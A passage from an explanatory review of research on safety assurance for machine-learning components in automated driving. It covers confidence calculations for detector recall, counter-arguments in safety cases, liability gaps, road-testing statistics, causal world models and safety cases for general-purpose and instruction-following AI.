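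The first two rows of the table apply the 2024 formulas to the published counts, with W = 2 and a base rate of one half. The last row is the published result.

| Evidence taken into account | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Test counts alone | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Test counts and label check | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Also the supplier's figure | 98.76% | below 98% |

If sampling error were the only uncertainty, the score would still be well over a percentage point above the target, so the doubt comes from the labels in the test data. After the label check, the interval is about as wide as if the team had tested 400 images instead of 40,000. Testing a hundred times as many images would hardly narrow it, because the three wrong labels and the limited size of the check would remain.

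On this calculation, the detector still meets the target after the label check and falls below it only when the supplier's figure is included. The paper does not explain where that figure comes from. The verdict therefore depends on the least supported input, and the team would do better to find out how the supplier arrived at it than to run more tests.

The discount is also crude because it lowers any score above the base rate, even though correcting the labels might raise the recall. A wrong label can make a correct detection look like a miss as easily as it can hide a real miss. The size of the drop depends on the base rate. If the base rate were 0.9, the expected recall after the label check would be 99.45%.

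### The traffic-sign experiment

Herd and Burton tried the method on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, which they trained on a German collection of traffic-sign images with 43 classes. They imagined a car that drives itself on the highway and hands control back to the driver at roadworks, so it must not miss a construction sign. The network recognised 470 of the 480 images of construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98%.

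The counts alone give an opinion of (0.975, 0.021, 0.004) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and a 95% interval from 95.6% to 99.1%. Herd and Burton suggest using the lower bound, 95.6%, from a safety perspective.

They then discounted the recall by the network's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches its actual success. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The score was 0.004, and the lower end of the interval fell to 94%. Fraunhofer's plain-language account of the experiment, *machine learning metrics as indicator for ai safety*, gives about 95%. The difference may come from the uncertainty of the calibration opinion. The paper prints it as 0.0002, which leads to about 95%, but the paper's own formula gives an uncertainty of 0.004, which leads to 94%.

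It is debatable whether calibration should lower the recall at all. Herd and Burton argue that a badly calibrated network may misclassify signs and so distort the counts. But the 470 successes already include any signs that the network recognised with too little confidence.

Finally, they considered coverage, meaning the share of relevant combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, that the dataset contains. They tried a range of values rather than measuring it. The lower end stayed at 94% with almost complete coverage, but fell to 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90%. This is the most useful part of the experiment, because a team can see from it which measurement would matter most. Herd and Burton concluded that a cautious estimate of the recall should be at most 94%. They added that further studies must establish how well such "subjective trust" matches the real statistical uncertainty.

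### Objections to the numbers

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in safety arguments and questioned whether the results can be relied on. Herd, Zacchi and Burton accept the point in *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (2024), citing the study for the view that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it computes. Burton and Herd had written in 2023 that quantitative methods depend on reliable inputs and are "themselves subject to uncertainty and subjective judgement".

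Herd, Zacchi and Burton give a good example of such judgement in their 2024 paper. They return to construction signs, this time with 500 recognised and 10 missed, and ask how confident one can be that the whole safety contract holds. That depends partly on whether the camera works as assumed. They had no measurements of this, so they rated the assumption "very likely true with high confidence" and converted the phrase into a belief of 0.874, a disbelief of 0.051 and an uncertainty of 0.075. They treated the system's behaviour when the assumption fails as completely unknown. The lower end of the interval was 89.6% for the top claim, compared with 96.4% for the measured recall.

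So most of the drop comes from a verbal rating and an admission of ignorance. The expected value of 98% is also puzzling, because the ordinary law of total probability, which the paper's method is meant to extend, gives about 94% with the same inputs.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) also use judgement, more directly, in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. They start from a traffic-cone detector with 2,334 detections and 106 misses. These counts leave an uncertainty of only 0.0008, so the researchers add more by hand to allow for their limited knowledge of the dataset's quality. As the car drives, confidence rises gradually while a safety indicator stays within its limit and falls at once when the indicator breaches it. They say that this rule is not standard Bayesian updating and that they chose it to react quickly to danger. That is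 a sensible aim for a warning system, but the rule makes the resulting number harder to interpret as a probability.

Another objection is that the formulas use only the total numbers of successes and failures, which treats all test cases as interchangeable. In *CUBICS*, Herd and colleagues argue that this is rarely adequate for machine learning, whose performance depends strongly on conditions. They keep subjective logic but form a separate opinion for each driving situation. When they combined the opinions for their road-image detector, the expected recall for people was the same 65% as before, but the uncertainty was 21 times as large. The test set had 24,650 people, and a simple count would give that much uncertainty if it had only about 1,150.

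Splitting the data creates categories with few examples, where the starting assumptions matter more. For the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the expected recall from 22% to 28%. On clear days the same change made almost no difference. Only one truck appeared on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method still gives an expected recall of 33%, which comes entirely from the starting assumptions. Herd and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign that more testing is needed.

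They acknowledge further limits. A realistic operating domain has dozens of conditions, so the number of combinations becomes unmanageable, as it did for tyre noise. The combined figure also does not account for situations nobody thought to define.

### Writing the counter-arguments down

A "dialectic" safety case includes the arguments against its claims as well as those for them. Safety engineers call these counter-arguments defeaters. A defeater can count against a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim, and the team must refute it, change the case or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, since people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Reducing Risk in Safety Critical Systems through Early Safety Case Development* (2026) likewise criticises traditional safety cases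 for concentrating on positive assertions.

In the recall example, a reviewer might write that the supplier has not explained why these images represent the roads where the car will drive. The team could respond with records of where and when the supplier collected the images, or restrict the car to roads that the data clearly cover. A reviewer would learn more from either response than from the adjusted score of 98.76%, which doesn't show this objection.

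Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, includes counter-arguments in its safety case. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases, makes the search for them a separate part of the assessment. Assessors first judge how well the evidence and reasoning support the claims, then look for doubts and try to resolve them, and finally consider the risk from those that remain. Under this method, arguments should also be "as deductive as possible", so that a reader can see where the case still relies on generalising from samples.

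Some researchers have tried counting defeaters. In one scheme, a claim scores 3/5 if three of its five known defeaters have been eliminated. Herd and Burton point out that this does not mean 60% confidence in the claim. The score also doesn't reflect how serious the remaining two defeaters are, and a team can raise it by listing objections that are easy to eliminate.

The strength of a dialectic case depends on who challenges it. The engineers who chose the domain model for the tyre-noise classifier are unlikely to think of a road surface they left out, which is a good reason for the outside review Burton and colleagues recommended.

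## Whole driving systems and AI beyond cars

A pedestrian detector can meet every requirement in its safety case and still be part of a dangerous car. The planning software may wrongly predict what a correctly detected person will do next, or the car may hand control to a driver who isn't paying attention. Burton therefore extends the safety argument to the whole driving system, the company that operates it and the authority that approves it.

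### Gaps in responsibility and liability

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) argue that handing decisions to a machine creates two gaps in addition to the semantic gap in its specification. The group included engineers, a lawyer and a philosopher.

The responsibility gap is a moral one, in which people may have helped to cause an accident but lacked the kind of control that would make them deserve blame. An engineer who chose training images three years ago contributed to what the car does today but could not have foreseen the particular decision that led to the accident, and the passenger had no control at all.

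The liability gap is a legal gap in which the injured person bears the loss because nobody meets the conditions for having to pay compensation. A law could close it, for instance by making the manufacturer pay regardless of fault, without settling the moral question.

All three gaps arise from an unpredictable environment, an unpredictable system and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. If a driver is on board, the specification can end with the car handing over control, but a driverless car's specification has to cover what the car should do even when no completely safe option remains.

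A network can learn what nobody can write down, but this does not remove the specification problem, because the developers then have to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. Burton and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" effect. In their example, a network rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

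They propose a different remedy for each gap. Makers can narrow the specification problem by keeping cars to well-mapped areas and adding parallel sensors, though this makes the car less useful and more expensive. For responsibility, they suggest that designers use reflective equilibrium, a method from philosophy in which people adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit. For liability, they propose "tech neutrality", partly to keep the law from creating perverse incentives. If victims could recover less from a machine's owner than from a human driver's employer, a taxi company could save on compensation by replacing its drivers with machines.

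### The company and the regulator

McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, studied accidents and disruptions in aviation, healthcare, railways, supply networks and buildings. They found that established safety controls work where organisations use them, and that some industries have reduced accidents over long periods. But engineering methods are not keeping up as systems become more complex and interconnected.

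Their framework has three layers: the technical system and the people who use it, the management of its operation, and its governance. One of their cases involved failings at all three layers. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and Arizona's oversight of the tests. A better detector might have prevented the collision, but it would not have corrected the other failings.

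In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) apply the framework to automated driving. They call a failure "systemic" if it results from interactions between parts of the system or between the system and its surroundings. Under the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions and argue that the unknown ones are rare enough. Burton and McDermid expect some to remain unknown in any system this complex, particularly those involving an unusual combination of circumstances. The car therefore needs resilience, the ability to cope with unforeseen events, as well as robustness against foreseen ones.

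Burton and McDermid also suggest that regulators, before approving a system for a task, assess how hard it is to model everything relevant to that task. A function that reads traffic signs and warns the driver about the speed limit is easier to assure than one that recognises pedestrians for a driverless car in a city. This seems a sensible basis for deciding where to allow learned functions first. However, no agreed criteria exist yet, and Burton and McDermid expect any measure to be relative.

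### The limit of road testing

Driving the complete car on public roads tests all the technical interactions together, so a carmaker might keep driving until the record is good enough. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton and colleagues calculate that the cars would have to cover about 11.6 million km without a collision to support a mean of 3.85 million km between collisions at 95% confidence.

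The calculation assumes that collisions occur at random and at a constant average rate. If the true mean distance between them is m million km, the probability of driving D million km without one is exp(−D/m). The distance has to be long enough that a car with a mean of only 3.85 million km would have just a 5% chance of a clean record:

exp(−D/3.85) = 0.05, so D = 3.85 × ln 20 ≈ 11.5.

The published 11.6 probably reflects the common shortcut of rounding ln 20 up to 3.

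A hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 km a year would need about 14 months to drive the required distance. If they had one collision in that time, the distance would rise to about 18.3 million km. Some targets are far stricter. Burton and McDermid mention 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour in connection with the EU's rules. By the same formula, that would take 30 million hours without an event, or 1.5 billion km at an average of 50 km/h.

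The clean record also applies only to the software version that produced it. Retraining changes a network's weights, and the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. Strictly, the count starts again from zero, so a maker that updates its software every few months would never finish a 14-month test. The maker could argue that most of the old evidence still applies, but it would need to show what the update left unchanged, which is difficult when millions of weights may have shifted at once.

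BMW's redundant design reportedly cuts the data needed by a factor of 100 or more. Engineers test each channel against a looser target and combine the results, as in the three-sensor calculation by Werling and colleagues. A hundredth of 11.5 million km is 115,000 km, which the hundred cars could drive in about four days, so repeating the test after each update becomes realistic. However, an update might make the channels more alike, for instance if the maker retrains two of them on the same images, so the team would have to check again that they fail independently.

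### Assurance after release

Burton had concluded years earlier that testing before release could not complete the argument. In *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), a University of York blog post he wrote while at Bosch, he said a perfect assurance argument "will never be possible during design time". He wanted makers to keep monitoring performance in the field so they could find weaknesses in the trained function and check their assumptions about the environment. Ideally, the safety requirements on the function would become stricter as the evidence improved. For example, a car might use radar to back up a new detector at first, then rely more on the detector later.

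Burton and McDermid divide this continuing work between the three layers. Engineers compare what the car does with what they predicted, and correct the differences. Managers coordinate the companies in the supply chain, so that a taxi operator's record of a near miss reaches the supplier that trained the detector. Regulators decide how much risk is acceptable and step in when a fleet exceeds it.

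The regulator can notice only if somebody chooses risk indicators before release. Burton and McDermid suggest basing them on similar systems or on earlier ones with less automation, following a French principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. They warn against reading too much into averages. A fleet that moves from quiet suburbs to a city centre may have more collisions even if its software is as good as before.

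They build on a proposal from Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that separates approval before release from monitoring afterwards. If the accident rate exceeds the target and only one maker's cars are responsible, the regulator works with that maker. If all makes have the same problem, the rules probably leave something out and need changing.

Burton and McDermid see an advantage in not having to settle the remaining risk before deployment. However, other road users are exposed to that risk while the evidence accumulates. Indicators such as hard braking could give earlier warning than collisions, but the maker would have to show that they predict collisions.

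A car could also do some of this monitoring itself. In a "self-adaptive" design, a second system monitors the driving system and restricts it when the risk rises, perhaps by reducing speed. The main difficulty, according to Burton and McDermid, is that the second system must detect dangers the first has missed. It therefore needs its own model of what makes a situation dangerous.

### Structural causal world models

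Burton is a co-author of *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti et al., 2026), which proposes a model that represents conditions in the environment, the context and the system itself, and defines when the system can operate safely. The model combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causal relations in a form that people can read and a computer can check.

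The causal part comes from structural causal models, in which each quantity depends on its direct causes and a random term:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ).

Here Xᵢ might be the distance at which the camera detects a person, with rain and darkness as its causes, and Uᵢ stands for everything the model treats as random. Engineers can change one quantity and calculate the effects.

A list of operating conditions doesn't allow this. In an invented example, a car's operational design domain permits heavy rain and speeds up to 54 km/h (15 m/s). The car begins to brake half a second after it detects a person, so at speed v and deceleration a its stopping distance is 0.5v + v²/(2a).

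| | Dry road | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the camera detects a person | 50 m | 25 m |
| Braking deceleration | 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Stopping distance from 54 km/h | 22 m | 30 m |

In heavy rain the car cannot stop in time, although it satisfies every entry on the list. The rain affects both the camera and the brakes, and a causal model represents both effects. Engineers could use the same equations in a run-time monitor. When the car detected heavy rain, the monitor would limit its speed to about 48 km/h so that it could stop within 25 metres.

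Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why a model that only predicts is not enough. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility itself affects safety. The correlation may not show that effect. If the drivers in the data slowed down in fog, for example, fog might look harmless, even though a car that kept its speed would be in danger.

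Burton acknowledges that such models are hard to scale. Twenty conditions with three levels each have about 3.5 billion combinations. Causal structure helps, because if each condition depends on at most three others, the engineers need at most 540 local descriptions (20 × 27). But they have to justify every causal link they left out, and a wrong omission may not show up until the car meets a combination where that link matters.

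Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with examples from autonomous driving, using it to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements. In their abstract, they describe the models as a basis for run-time monitoring but report no test in a vehicle, so the method's usefulness in a moving car remains to be shown.

### Burton on AI in general

In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) distinguish difficulties that come from the task from those that come from the technique. A busy street, for example, is hard to specify whatever technique the engineers use, while sensitivity to small changes in input comes from using a neural network. Replacing the network with a more transparent model, as in the tyre-noise classifier, helps only with difficulties that come from the technique.

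They use automatic emergency braking to show what a proof of safety could look like. Let S be the set of situations that engineers know to be safe, and EB(S) the situations that can follow when the car brakes from any of them. The system is safe if

EB(S) ⊆ S,

which means that braking never takes the car out of the safe set. The proof applies only if the engineers have defined S correctly and the car can tell whether it is in S, and both of these depend on uncertain perception. Rueß and Burton therefore aim to make a system "as certain as reasonably possible", by analogy with the established principle of reducing risk as far as reasonably possible. They describe their own account as somewhat speculative and say that many of its claims need further support.

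In 2023 Burton and McDermid limited their approach to machine learning for specific tasks in a well-defined context. They left out end-to-end learning and artificial general intelligence, which they said needed much more research and public debate. They also said that nobody should consider giving safety-related tasks in an open environment to a system that can change its own goals, even if it were feasible to build one.

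End-to-end learning and agentic AI have since become more pressing, and Burton warns that his methods will be harder to apply to both. In an end-to-end driving system, one network turns camera images into steering and braking. The network may contain no separate pedestrian detector for which engineers could write a safety contract. An AI agent chooses its own sequence of actions, so developers cannot list in advance every situation its actions will lead to. Burton prefers systems with a world model that people can inspect.

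Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, funds his work in this area. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes a closely related proposal. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks each proposed action against both. This scheme closely resembles EB(S) ⊆ S and has a similar weakness, because the verifier can only check what happens in the model.

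Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, give a reason to doubt that such models can be faithful enough. At an intersection, a clear road may be the most likely future, but whether the car accelerates should depend on whether a pedestrian might step out from behind an obstruction. A model trained mainly to predict likely futures may discard this information, and more accurate probabilities do not help if the model doesn't include the pedestrian. Ma and colleagues also point out that driving data show only the results of the actions drivers took, so predictions about the alternatives rest on further assumptions.

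They wrote mainly about learned world models, but engineers can also leave the pedestrian out of a model they build by hand. Burton and McDermid had already observed in 2023 that the choice of model limits which systemic failures anyone can predict. A reviewer can read the kind of model Burton prefers and ask where the hidden pedestrian is, which makes it a good tool for criticism. However, a probability calculated from it does not account for hazards the model leaves out.

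Burton is still mostly interested in AI that can physically hurt people today. In his 2024 interview with the University of York, he said that safe AI is not only about existential risk from runaway superintelligent systems, but added that we should not underestimate this risk.

### Safety cases for general AI and for cars that take instructions

Other researchers have taken safety cases further into areas that Burton and McDermid left out. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, provide templates for generative and agentic systems. Developers often discover what such a system can do only after training it, and they may have no correct answers to test it against. They then argue by comparison, for example that the system is no worse than the process it replaces. This resembles the French principle, but Lee and colleagues note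 that nobody may ever have certified the older process as safe.

Updates are a bigger problem for a company that builds a product on another firm's language model than for a carmaker. The company may not control when the model changes, or even be told that it has. The evidence in its safety case can therefore become outdated even if the company changes nothing.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving. People can use a general model for so many purposes that its overall risk is intractable to assess. A defined domain would give assessors something specific to examine. The idea fits Burton's approach well. It will work best where the provider can enforce the limits. A provider can block a car's automated mode outside a mapped area, but chatbot users can disguise what they are asking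 for.

Two of Burton's co-authors on *Mind the Gaps* have criticised how AI developers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for the most capable general models concentrate on the decision to deploy, with developers arguing from tests of a finished model that found no unacceptable behaviour. In aerospace, they say, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the case. They want the argument to start before training, when developers can still change the data or the design. Burton did not write this paper, but he also calls for assurance throughout a system's life.

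In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) examine vision-language-action models, which use camera images and spoken or written instructions to produce driving actions. Some instructions are dangerous, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. Their method adds an analysis of safe instructions to a conventional hazard analysis, because the car must still follow some instructions to reach its destination. They provide two reusable GSN patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts suitable ones.

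They developed the argument for SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator, using nine situations such as overtaking, changing lanes and reversing. The argument can treat the model largely as a closed box, so it can be used where Burton's contracts for separate components cannot. But its stated context includes the simulator and the assumption that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, which real ones do not. Whether the instruction "reverse" is dangerous depends on whether anyone is behind the car, so even an argument about instructions needs evidence that the model detects people.
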